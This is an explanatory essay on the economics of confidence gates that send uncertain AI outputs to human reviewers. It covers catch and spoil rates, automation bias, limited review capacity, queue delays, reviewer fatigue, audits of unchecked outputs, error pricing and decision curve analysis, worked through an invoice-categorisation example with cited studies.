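Errors also get past clinicians in ordinary practice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 patient records from 16 clinics in Kenya. The AI made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of these visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. The tool also led clinicians to remove the risk entirely from 118 of their own initial notes. But a confidence gate depends on how well clinicians catch the AI's mistakes, which the tool's overall benefit doesn't measure.

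AI advice can also make a reviewer abandon a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to change their minds 67 times about whether the share was above 25%. They corrected a wrong judgment 29 times and gave up a right one 38 times. An AI that erred less often would improve this balance, but the experts couldn't reliably filter out its mistakes.

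Training doesn't necessarily protect reviewers from a model's errors. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, and those whose version contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about the diagnosis.

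The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They accepted more wrong figures when they had to enter the correct figure after flagging an error. A company might therefore catch more errors by letting the bookkeeper reject a category with one click and having someone else find the right one. In the study, a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect, and people skeptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who favored automation.

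AI help can make reviewers more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking requests that a court rule against a defendant who hasn't responded. The assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. For one major type of defect, reviewers got better at both rejecting invalid cases and accepting valid ones. In Xu and colleagues' study, showing people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy on the hardest questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of that gain came from questions where the AI was right, and the improvement where it was wrong wasn't statistically significant.

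Whether to show the AI's answer therefore depends on how often the escalated outputs are wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, seeing the AI's prediction lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 10 points where the AI was right about 10% of the time, and raised it by 5 points where the AI was right 91% of the time. A straight line between these results suggests clinicians do better without the prediction when more than about 36% of predictions are wrong. The exact figure won't carry over to other tasks, but a gate that works well sends the AI's errors to review, and those are the cases where seeing the AI's answer does the most harm.

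### Measuring reviewers at work

A company should measure the catch and spoil rates on outputs that the gate has escalated, with reviewers using the same screen and information as in normal work. Tests on randomly chosen invoices would include too many easy ones, and tests without AI would miss the effects of automation bias and abstention messages. The workload should also be realistic, since tired or hurried reviewers may make more mistakes.

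Lonkar proposes recording whether the reviewer corrected an AI error, accepted one, changed a correct output or passed an unclear case to someone else. To tell which happened, the company needs to know each invoice's correct category. A second bookkeeper could categorize a random sample of the reviewed invoices without seeing the AI's category or the first bookkeeper's decision. If they saw either one, they might repeat a mistake, and the company would count it as correct.

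The spoil rate is hard to measure because spoiled outputs are rare. The gate sends the bookkeeper 120 correct invoices, and at a 2% rate the bookkeeper would spoil only two or three of them. Even if the bookkeeper spoiled none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, the 95% upper limit from Lonkar's formula. To estimate a 2% rate to within one percentage point, the company would need about 750 reviewed invoices that were correct before review.

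If the AI is an agent that keeps working after a correction, the measurement must also cover what it does next. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, gave clinical AI systems detailed corrections after their first error. The corrections resolved 73.6% of the errors, but in 30.2% of cases the system soon made a new, potentially unsafe decision. Some of those decisions would probably have happened anyway. A simple instruction to reconsider was followed by such decisions in 19.7% of cases, but it resolved only 24.8% of the original errors. A company that counted only the original errors would overstate the value of both kinds of review.

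A company that hasn't measured its reviewers' accuracy can still check how much its decision depends on it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) does this in a simulation of the US food-aid program. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI flags, then tries 60% and 100%. When people review only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target at 60% and 21 reach it at 100%.

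With a spoil rate of 2%, reviewing the 200 invoices saves money as long as the bookkeeper catches more than 15.5% of the errors. Reviewing the other 800 loses money even if the bookkeeper is perfect. So the company needs only a rough estimate of the bookkeeper's accuracy to start using the gate, provided it keeps the cutoff that separates these two groups.

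## What changes when reviewers can handle only so many cases?

A gate can flag more cases than people have time to check. In the invoice example, it flags 200 of the 1,000 invoices. Suppose the bookkeeper, who for now makes no mistakes, has time for only 100 reviews. All 200 flagged invoices have the same stated error probability, so the bookkeeper has to pick 100 at random. On average, 40 of those are wrong. The reviews cost $500 and prevent $4,000 of losses, so the gate saves $3,500 instead of $7,000.

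Having time to review one more flagged invoice would save an average of $35. After 200 reviews, no flagged invoices remain, and each further review loses an average of $2.50.

| Reviews | Errors caught | Saved | Gain from one more review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $35 |
| 100 | 40 | $3,500 | $35 |
| 200 | 80 | $7,000 | −$2.50 |
| 600 | 90 | $6,000 | −$2.50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $5,000 | none left |

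A limit on reviews makes ranking more important. The perfectly calibrated system that gives every invoice a 10% chance of error saves $5,000 when the bookkeeper can review everything. With only 100 reviews, the bookkeeper has to choose invoices at random, finds about 10 errors and saves $500. That is one-seventh of what the badly calibrated system saves with the same number of reviews.

Calibration matters less for choosing which cases to review, since the bookkeeper can review the least confident outputs first. It still matters for deciding how much reviewing to pay for, since a manager who trusts the stated 6% might not hire the help that would double the savings.

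An AI system's accuracy is also a poor guide to how many reviewers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 points. Reaching a 76% reliability target required people to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

### The value of a slot

Let s be the value of a slot, the amount the company would save if reviewers had time for one more case. A review now has two costs. The company pays c for the review and gives up s by not reviewing something else. The review is worth its slot when

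$$r > \frac{c + s}{L}$$

where r is the error probability and L the cost of an error. To find s, the company starts at zero, which gives the usual threshold of c/L. If too many outputs are above the threshold, it raises s until the number fits the available slots. If there are more slots than worthwhile reviews, s stays at zero and some slots go unused.

With 100 slots and the true error rates, s is $35 and the threshold is 40%. All 200 flagged invoices would qualify if s were any lower, and none would if it were any higher, so the company picks 100 of them at random. Scores with more than two levels would make the cutoff less abrupt.

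The formula also works when errors differ in cost. If a review costs $5 and its slot is worth another $35, an invoice on which a mistake would cost $1,000 should be reviewed when its error probability is above 4%. If a mistake would cost $25, the threshold is 160%, so the invoice is never reviewed. A company that ranked invoices by error probability alone would put a 40% chance of a $25 error ahead of a 10% chance of a $1,000 error, although after the $5 review cost, the first review saves an average of $5 and the second saves $95.

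If reviews also take different amounts of time, the company should rank cases by expected saving per minute of review. In 20 minutes, a reviewer could do four five-minute reviews that save $35 each, for a total of $140, or one 20-minute review that saves $60.

The value of a slot helps choose which cases to review, but it shouldn't go into the net benefit formula, because nobody pays the $35. A manager who put the 40% threshold into the formula would get a net benefit of zero for the flagged invoices, since exactly 40% of them are wrong, even though the gate was saving $3,500. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts for end-of-life care, avoids this mistake by setting the risk threshold according to the number of alerts wanted and valuing the outcomes separately.

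Yu and colleagues prove that with at most k reviews, the policy that saves the most in expectation is to review the k cases with the largest expected savings, stopping early if the savings reach zero. Added capacity therefore has diminishing returns, because each new review goes to the best remaining case, which can't save more than the one before it. The proof assumes that reviewing one case doesn't change the savings from any other, but that fails if reviewers get tired or a queue builds up.

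In practice, a company can only estimate the savings, and the best way to estimate them can depend on review capacity. When Yu and colleagues fixed the share of river days that people reviewed, an error predictor trained on the raw weather and river data had the lowest cost at 5% to 10%. Chow's rule was best at 15% to 20%, and another confidence-based method was best at 30% to 50%. A company should therefore compare scoring methods at the number of reviews it can carry out.

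How quickly the returns from extra review diminish depends on how many of the AI's outputs have low confidence. Muric and Minton calculated the best F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, for different review budgets. In one simulation, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of about 0.93. In their company's system for matching duplicate records, where confidence is very high for most pairs, reviewing under 3% gave more than 0.985, and reviewing nearly 5% raised it only to about 0.99. They didn't have the correct answers for the real records, so the figures for that system assume that its scores are calibrated and its reviewers are perfect.

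### Which errors can a reviewer fix?

Some errors are harder to correct than others, so the catch rate can vary between cases. Suppose one group of invoices is wrong 40% of the time, but the bookkeeper can correct only a tenth of the errors because the receipts are missing. Another group is wrong 20% of the time, and the bookkeeper can correct every error. A review prevents an average loss of $4 in the first group, which is less than the review costs, and $20 in the second.

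*Intervention effects based on potential benefit* (Levis, Ben-Michael and Kennedy, 2024) derives a similar rule for programs that can reach only part of a population. Such a program does the most good by choosing the people with the largest expected improvement over what they would have done anyway. This improvement depends on how likely they are to choose the worse option and how much the better one would help them.

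In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on AI answers about financial reports and scientific claims. They built a set of 720 answers, 360 of them wrong, and allowed 144 (20%) to be reviewed. Even if every review went to a wrong answer, 60% of the wrong answers would go unreviewed.

One queue ranked the answers by their estimated risk of being wrong. The other used the same risk score but multiplied it by two numbers that depended on the apparent type of error, one for how easy the error is to correct and one for how much harm it does. (The full formula also divides by the cost of a review, which was the same for every answer.)

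| | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers not reviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Share of wrong answers still exposed after repair | 0.881 | 0.716 | 0.600 |

Wrong answers filled nearly all the slots in both queues. But only about 43 of the errors in the risk queue could be repaired, compared with about 102 in the review-value queue. Counting only the errors that reach a reviewer would have shown almost no difference between the two.

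Park and colleagues used the benchmark's rules to decide which errors could be repaired, and did not measure whether people could repair them. The rules treated an altered number as always repairable, because the correct number was in the source, and treated wrong conclusions and overstatements of how widely a finding applied as never repairable. Because the type of error influenced both the ranking and whether the error counted as repairable, the experiment was likely to favor the review-value queue. The experiment shows that the choice of ranking can matter a lot when some errors are much easier to fix than others, but it does not show how large the gain would be with real reviewers.

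The review-value queue did worse than the risk queue when Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity. Their benchmark treats a wrong conclusion as three times as serious as an altered number. With this weighting, 66.8% of the total harm went unreviewed under the review-value queue, compared with 54.9% under the risk queue. The repair measure also doesn't count the benefit of stopping an answer that the reviewer can't correct. If reviewers can withhold a dangerous answer or pass it to a specialist, the risk queue may be the better choice.

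The gain also depends on the ease-of-correction values that Park and colleagues chose. When they raised the two inputs to those values by 0.2 for every error type, the review-value queue's share still exposed after repair rose to 0.888, slightly worse than the risk queue's. With random changes of up to 0.2, the review-value queue still won 94.3% of the time. It also won by 0.551 to 0.632 when only 5% of the answers were wrong, a more realistic rate for many systems. A company could replace the assumed values with its own reviewers' catch rates for each error type.

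Catch rates differ between reviewers too. Suppose a senior bookkeeper catches 95% of all errors, while a junior catches 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The senior is better at both, but if each has time for only half of the cases, the senior should take the hard ones. Yu and colleagues mention an earlier method for such problems, DeCCaF (Alves and colleagues, 2024), which assigns cases among an AI and several experts, accounting for each expert's workload limit and the different costs of errors.

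### Limited beds and limited staff

Hospitals face the same problem when a model flags more patients than they can treat. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) defines realized net benefit as the net benefit achievable with the available resources. In one of its examples, a hypothetical model flags patients for admission to intensive care when only three beds are free. If the model correctly flags a fourth patient, ordinary net benefit rises even though the hospital has no bed for that patient.

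For a gate, the corresponding step is to count only the outputs that a reviewer reaches. With 100 slots, these are 40 wrong invoices and 60 correct ones:

$$\frac{40}{1000} - \frac{60}{1000} \times \frac{1}{19} = 0.0368$$

At $95 per net error caught, that is $3,500 per 1,000 invoices, the same as before.

Singh and colleagues then let the hospital convert surgical beds into intensive care beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost net benefit, but false positives carry a higher penalty. They also found that the best way to allocate the beds changes once the calculation includes the limit.

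A company could use overtime in the same way. Suppose it can buy reviews beyond the first 100 for $20 each. The threshold for an overtime review is 20%, and 40% of the 100 flagged invoices still waiting are wrong. Reviewing them costs $2,000 and prevents $4,000 of losses, so total savings rise from $3,500 to $5,500. Savings would reach $7,000 if these reviews cost $5 each, like the first 100.

In an earlier hospital simulation, the benefit of extra capacity levelled off quickly. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, studied a model at Stanford Hospital that predicted which patients would die within a year. A high prediction prompted doctors to talk with the patient about their wishes for future care. The simulation covered 5,000 days, with an average of 9.4 new patients a day, and used 178 real admissions that a nurse had reviewed.

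Capacity for one conversation a day gave just under half the benefit of unlimited capacity. Capacity for five gave nearly all of it, because the model rarely flagged more than four patients in a day. But the limit applied only to patients for whom the conversation was appropriate. Patients flagged by mistake added to the costs without using a slot, so a real hospital would probably need more capacity for the same benefit.

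### Staffing and delay

A company usually has to pay reviewers to be available even when there is little to review, and a price of $5 per review leaves out that cost. If it adds $3,000 per 1,000 invoices, the gate's savings fall from $7,000 to $4,000, or from $3,500 to $500 if there is time for only 100 reviews. This fixed cost lowers net benefit by 31.6 net errors per 1,000 invoices. It doesn't affect which invoices are worth reviewing, but it can make even the best gate cost more than it saves.

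*Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation of hospital readmissions in which a care provider sees two patients each day, the two with the highest predicted risk who haven't already been chosen. The simulation estimates the savings from the readmissions the provider prevents, then subtracts the provider's cost, such as wages.

When the company has already paid for the bookkeeper's time, an extra review costs nothing until the slots run out. Suppose it has paid $1,500 for 300 slots and the gate flags 200 invoices. If the bookkeeper never changes a correct category to a wrong one, the 100 spare slots should go to invoices that the gate would otherwise accept. Reviewing those invoices would catch 2.5 more errors on average, which is worth $250.

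Work also arrives unevenly. Suppose the gate flags 50 invoices on one day and 150 on the next, and the bookkeeper can review 100 a day. Average demand equals capacity, but 50 invoices are left over at the end of the second day. They form a queue if they can wait overnight. Otherwise, a quarter of all the flagged invoices go unreviewed.

In the simplest queue model, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random times, and the length of a review also varies at random. The average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

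$$\text{time in system} = \frac{\text{average review time}}{1 - \text{load}}$$

where the load is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. The table assumes that a review takes six minutes on average. The last column, which follows from the same model, includes the delay that a new case causes for the cases behind it.

| Load | Time in system, in review times | Time in system | Total delay added by one more case |
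|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 80% | 5 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 10 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 95% | 20 | 2 hours | 40 hours |

Delay grows steeply near full load because a reviewer can't save idle minutes for a busy period. A reviewer with 20% of the day free clears a backlog fairly quickly, but one with 5% free may still be working through it when the next rush comes. Cases wait less when several reviewers share a queue, though the delay still rises steeply near full load.

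Suppose each hour of delay costs the company $1 per invoice. At 80% load, escalating one more invoice costs $5 for the review and $2.50 in delay, which raises the threshold from 5% to 7.5%. At 95% load, the delay costs $40 and the threshold rises to 45%. A flagged invoice with a 40% chance of error is then not worth escalating, even though the bookkeeper could find time to review it. A company that plans to keep its reviewers busy all day will therefore lose part of the gate's value to delays.

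A review can come too late to help. At Stanford, 57% of hospital stays lasted three days or less, so many patients could go home before the conversation took place. In the simulation by Jung and colleagues, the benefit fell to about 75% of the best case when conversations took an average of two days to complete, and to 62.5% when they took four.

A second chance to act made up for much of this. The hospital achieved about 66% of the best case when it had room for three conversations a day, conversations took an average of two days to complete, and 10% of patients declined. This rose to 76% if an outpatient clinic could reach half of the patients the hospital had missed. At every starting capacity, adding this outpatient follow-up helped more than adding one inpatient conversation a day. Similarly, a company might gain more by correcting flagged invoices later, before it closes its accounts,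 than by hiring a faster bookkeeper.

### Tired and hurried reviewers

Reviewers who have too many cases may keep up by spending less time on each one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs times the time needed to review each one properly can't exceed the time reviewers have. As evidence of what happens when time is short, it cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

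A bookkeeper could hurry through all 200 flagged invoices in the time meant for careful review of 100. Hurrying would give better results only if the bookkeeper caught more than 40 of the 80 errors, or even more if haste led them to replace some correct categories with wrong ones. An organization that measures only how many cases its reviewers complete wouldn't notice if hurrying made the results worse.

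The evidence on fatigue is less direct. A vigilance decrement is a decline in how often people detect what they are looking for as a task goes on. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined more than 170,000 cases read by seven people at one English screening center. Readers recalled patients for further tests at a rate 2.3% higher in the first 10 cases after a break of over an hour than in the next 10. This suggests that time since a break affects decisions, but not that accuracy fell, because the additional recalls could have been cancers or false alarms. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, wrote that little was known about the vigilance decrement in radiologists.

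*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. The paper's gate tracks how many cases a reviewer has already handled, so it can send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave a similar one to the AI later in the day. During training, a penalty on escalation rises whenever the workload exceeds its limit, much like the value of a review slot.

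When the same share of cases was escalated, this gate was more accurate than gates built on the assumption that human performance is constant. But Zhang and colleagues simulated the fatigue. In one simulation, the reviewer's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% during a warm-up and then drops toward 70%. The results are good evidence that a gate can adapt to fatigue of this kind, but they don't show how quickly real reviewers tire.

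A lighter workload alone may not help reviewers catch more errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific problems.

None of these studies measured how the catch rate changes as a confidence gate sends people more AI outputs. A company can find out by measuring the catch rate separately for busy and quiet days, and for the start and end of a shift. If the rate is lower under a heavy load, the company should use the lower rate to calculate the value of adding cases to the queue.

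## How can net benefit be estimated when accepted outputs are never checked?

A gate's net benefit depends on how many outputs are wrong, but the company running it learns this only for the outputs its reviewers see. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper, again assumed to make no mistakes, finds the 80 errors among the 200 escalated invoices. Nobody checks the 800 accepted invoices, so the 20 errors among them stay hidden. To estimate how many errors it accepted, the company has to check a random sample of those 800 invoices.

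### What a running gate reveals

Even without that sample, the company can compare its gate with reviewing nothing, because that comparison depends only on the escalated invoices. The bookkeeper reviewed 200 and found that 40% were wrong, so the reviews saved $7,000.

Reviewing every invoice is better than using the gate if more than 5% of the unchecked invoices are wrong. The error rate among the escalated invoices can't be used to estimate that share, because the gate selects invoices that are more likely to be wrong. Complaints reveal only some of the errors in the unchecked invoices. If the company counted only the errors its reviewers found, it would wrongly conclude that the gate had escalated every incorrect invoice.

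Suppose the company draws 200 accepted invoices at random and the bookkeeper finds five errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, so the true rate could still be above the 5% threshold. Ten errors in 400 invoices would give the same estimate, but the whole interval would fall below 5%.

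| Audit result | 95% interval for the error rate | Gate's savings over "review all", per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong out of 200 | 0.8% to 5.7% | −$560 to $3,360 |
| 10 wrong out of 400 | 1.2% to 4.6% | $320 to $3,040 |

The larger audit costs $2,000 and corrects errors worth $1,000, so its net cost is $1,000. Audits need to be larger when errors are expensive, because the threshold error rate is lower. If the bookkeeper found no errors, 72 invoices would be enough to exclude a rate of 5%. Excluding a rate of 0.5%, which is the threshold when an error costs $1,000, would take 736 invoices.

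The auditor shouldn't choose invoices because they look suspicious. The company can sample some kinds of invoice more heavily, but it must correct for this. If large invoices are a tenth of the accepted ones and half of the audit, each large one should count one-ninth as much as a small one. The company needs to repeat the audit from time to time, since the mix of invoices may change.

### Estimating hidden errors from reviewed cases

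The simplest way to estimate the number of hidden errors without paying for an audit is to add up the system's stated error probabilities. For the 800 accepted invoices, this gives 8 errors, but there are 20.

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one based on past reviews. GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided at each change of drugs whether the patient had started a new line of therapy (roughly, a new stage of treatment). Clinicians had already judged every history, so the researchers could simulate a gradual review and check each estimate against the truth.

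Their method sorts the changes into types, such as adding a drug or repeating a treatment, and counts how often clinicians overturned the model's decisions of each type. It uses the counts to estimate the chance that each remaining decision is right, then multiplies these chances to get the chance (C) that a patient's whole history is right. The estimated share of patients with an undetected error is

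$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in U}(1 - C_i)$$

where U is the set of unreviewed patients and N is the number of all patients, reviewed or not.

The estimate was cautious. It fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients, when the true figure was already 2.1%. The true figure had reached 5% at 42%. When the formula used the model's own confidence, the estimate didn't fall to 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84% of patients. GPT-5-mini gave 96% of its decisions a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, so its scores barely separated good decisions from bad ones. Multiplying the scores probably made the estimate too high, because an average history contains nearly six decisions, and six decisions at 9 out of 10 imply only a 53% chance that the whole history is right.

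The 2.1% is a share of all patients. Among the 44% whom nobody had reviewed, it corresponds to an error rate of about 4.8%. A company judging a gate needs this second kind of rate to compare with the review threshold.

The method also assumes that clinicians would overturn decisions of a given type about equally often in reviewed and unreviewed patients, even though it picks the patients with the most doubtful decisions for review. This assumption caused no problems in the simulation, but all 100 simulated groups came from the same 136 patients. A random audit doesn't need the assumption, so a company that uses such an estimate should check the estimate with at least a small random audit.

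### Choosing a cutoff and testing it

Before launch, a company can avoid the problem of hidden errors by having people label a random sample of all the system's outputs. It can then estimate net benefit in four steps:

1. Agree on a plausible range for the cost of a review and the cost of an error before seeing any results.
2. Choose the cutoff on one part of the labeled outputs.
3. Freeze the cutoff.
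4. On the rest of the labeled outputs, calculate the net benefit of the gate, "review all" and "review none" over the agreed range of costs.

The first step keeps managers from choosing whichever costs favor the gate. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* lists recommending thresholds based on the results as one of the errors. The later steps are necessary because a cutoff that looks best on one set of cases does so partly by luck.

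*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) shows that the error rate among accepted answers can be higher on fresh data than on the data used to choose the cutoff. Laya is a small open model that answers multiple-choice questions about business records such as invoices and security alerts. Nandakishore preregistered the plan for the main analysis. On 200 cases with five questions each, Nandakishore recalibrated the scores and chose the lowest cutoff that kept the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%. The rate was 9.2% on those cases and 14.0% on 200 fresh ones.

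The scores were still useful. If reviewers corrected every escalated error, 90.6% of the final answers on the fresh cases would be right, compared with about 84% if the gate escalated the same number of cases at random.

But suppose an error costs as much as ten reviews, so that the review threshold is 10%. On the first 200 cases, the gate seems better than reviewing everything. On the fresh cases it is worse, because errors among accepted answers cost an average of 1.4 reviews per answer, while checking each answer would take only one. A company that tested the gate only on the first 200 cases would therefore have chosen the wrong policy. The gate still easily beats reviewing nothing, since about 43% of the escalated answers were wrong.

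The failure came from using the same 1,000 answers to recalibrate the scores and to choose the cutoff. The recalibration method, isotonic regression, did well in Perez-Lebel and colleagues' tests, but with so little data it fitted chance patterns in the sample and pushed many of that sample's errors below the cutoff. The fresh cases weren't harder. When Nandakishore ranked answers by the original scores and accepted the same share of each set, the error rate was 14.3% on the first set and 12.7% on the fresh one.

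Two alternatives worked better, though Nandakishore tried them only after seeing the failure. Recalibrating with a single parameter gave error rates of 9.4% on the first set and 10.0% on the second, with 60% of answers accepted instead of 67%. Choosing a cutoff where the upper end of the confidence interval was below 10% gave an error rate of 10.1% on fresh cases, with 53% accepted. Nandakishore also suggests recalibrating on one half of the fitting data and choosing the cutoff on the other half.

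In this study, another AI model supplied the reference answers, so an "error" is a disagreement with that model. The five answers about each case tended to be right or wrong together, which made the confidence interval for accuracy about 1.19 times as wide as it would be for independent answers. Making up for that would take roughly 40% more data. Errors in an invoice audit can cluster in the same way if many invoices come from one supplier.

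### Putting a price on errors and reviews

A review costs roughly the reviewer's time multiplied by their pay. Errors are harder to price. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the price of an error as the amount an organization would pay to avoid it. As an example, they estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice payouts:

$$\text{price of an error} = \text{average payout} \times P(\text{lawsuit} \mid \text{error})$$

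One estimate of the price of a wrong diagnosis uses an average lawsuit payout of $500,000. The assumptions are that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, that two-thirds of lawsuits involve a real error and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. About one error in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, so the price per error is $333. The same passage also gives a price of about $1,000. If a doctor's review cost $25, the threshold for review would be a 7.5% chance of error at the lower price and 2.5% at the higher one. Both prices leave out the harm to patients who don't sue.

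When the right price is uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson recommend finding the best option at each price in a range. If the same option is best over a wide range, as is often the case, the organization doesn't need a precise price.

Bachar and colleagues, who tested gates for content moderation, estimated the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the business a company would lose when customers left over uncaught mistakes. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so a judgment was worth reviewing only if its chance of being wrong was above a threshold of about 64%. Including the harm to people who see a violent threat would raise the cost of an error and lower the threshold.

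They compared their trained error predictor with three scores based on token probabilities: the probability of the most likely answer, its lead over the second most likely, and entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. On English texts, the trained predictor had the lowest reported cost for all seven LLMs, 29% to 71% below the best of the other scores. But, as noted earlier, the cost formula counts every caught error twice. The costs in the table are recalculated from the published totals to count each caught error once. Accepting every judgment costs $127.

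| LLM | Reported cost of trained gate | Share of reviews that found an error | Cost with each catch counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $38 | 68% | $123 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $41 | 63% | $128 |
| GPT-4o | $51 | 62% | $130 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $45 | 55% | $143 |
| Qwen3-14B | $56 | 52% | $147 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $69 | 46% | $162 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $77 | 45% | $164 |

By Hoessly's rule, these gates beat "review none" only if reviewers find an error in more than 64% of the outputs they check, and only the gate for GPT-4o-mini does. By the same calculation, none of the nine gates for short videos saved money, although one roughly broke even. The trained predictor was still better than the token-probability scores for six of the seven LLMs on the text data.

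The double counting may also have affected the choice of cutoff. If the predictor's scores were calibrated, the best cutoff would be a confidence of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The published formula counts each catch at twice its value, so a review seems worthwhile when the chance of error is only 32%, and the best cutoff would rise to 0.68. Bachar and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0.35 to 0.70 and consistently found the best near 0.5, which matches neither figure. The scores therefore probably weren't calibrated, perhaps because the researchers had removed many correct judgments from the training data.

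A tuned cutoff doesn't have to match the theoretical one, since tuning can make up for uncalibrated scores. But tuning with a formula that overvalues caught errors leads to too many reviews. With a corrected formula, the best cutoff would probably be lower and some of these gates might save money.

Testing a range of weights for errors relative to reviews would also have been more useful to a platform than testing a single ratio. The gate for GPT-4o-mini caught about 100 of 150 errors and left about 6.6% of the accepted judgments wrong, so it beats both accepting everything and reviewing everything if one error counts as much as about 1.5 to 15 reviews. The study weighted an error at about 1.6 reviews, near the bottom of that range, so the gate could be much more valuable to a platform that gives errors more weight.

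These figures apply to an artificial mix of cases, because the researchers fixed the number of errors in the test sets. Changing the mix can change whether a gate appears worth using. If a company threw out half of the correct invoices before its test, the error rate among accepted invoices would appear to be 4.9% instead of 2.5%. At a 5% threshold, the gate would then look barely better than reviewing everything. A company should test on a random sample of its real cases, or weight the results to restore the real mix.

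### Does the gain have to be statistically significant?

Suppose the company tests its frozen cutoff on 1,000 fresh invoices and gets the same counts as in the example. The gate saves $2,000 more than reviewing everything, with a 95% interval of about $1,100 to $2,900. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) recommends finding such intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the labeled cases, with replacement, and recalculates the net benefit each time. The middle 95% of at least 1,000 results forms the interval.

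The confidence interval should be for the difference in net benefit between two policies, since a sample with unusually many errors raises the net benefit of both. Researchers often compare separate intervals instead. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires*, a study of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease, found that one model had the highest or nearly the highest net benefit over a wide range of thresholds, but urged caution because the model's confidence band overlapped those of the others.

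Some of the researchers who developed decision curves now argue that confidence intervals shouldn't determine the choice at all. The 2023 paper *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of a statistician who must take one of two buses to catch a train. In past data, one bus arrived in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, because it is more likely to arrive in time. A doctor whose patient is waiting must likewise choose whether to do a biopsy, whereas a scientist can leave a hypothesis undecided.

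The paper also shows how much data a significance test can require. In its hypothetical study of 600 patients, using a model at a 10% risk threshold was equivalent to avoiding 9 biopsies per 100 patients without missing any cancers. The advantage over biopsying everyone narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). At a threshold of 7.5%, the study would need about 12,000 patients to have a reasonable chance of a significant result. At 5%, even 250,000 would be too few. Doctors who waited for significance would meanwhile give their patients the option that looked worse. *Decision curve analysis* recommends choosing the policy with the highest estimated net benefit and using the uncertainty to decide whether to collect more data.

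The paper reports an earlier opposing argument by Kerr and colleagues that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when the current policy is to treat no one. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (Cruz and Korthauer, 2023) notes that replacing an established practice too early can cause irreversible harm, so people who want to avoid that risk may reasonably wait for more data. Cruz and Korthauer propose calculating the probability that a model is better than both simple policies, which *Decision curve analysis* also supports. The two papers disagree mainly about whether uncertainty can justify keeping the old practice for now.

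The same calculation works for the invoice audit. If every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, five errors in 200 invoices give a 94% probability that the true rate is below 5%, and ten in 400 give 99%. A company that can easily change the cutoff back should keep the gate in either case, but one that plans to dismiss its bookkeepers has good reason to want the larger audit first.

Value-of-information analysis estimates how much a decision-maker loses on average by not knowing for certain which policy is best. *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a model that predicts death after a heart attack. At a 2% threshold, the net benefit of using the model was 0.0020 higher than that of treating everyone, and the expected loss from uncertainty was 0.0005. Over a year of heart attacks in the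 United States, that loss is equivalent to 400 true positives, which is enough to justify further testing, according to the paper.

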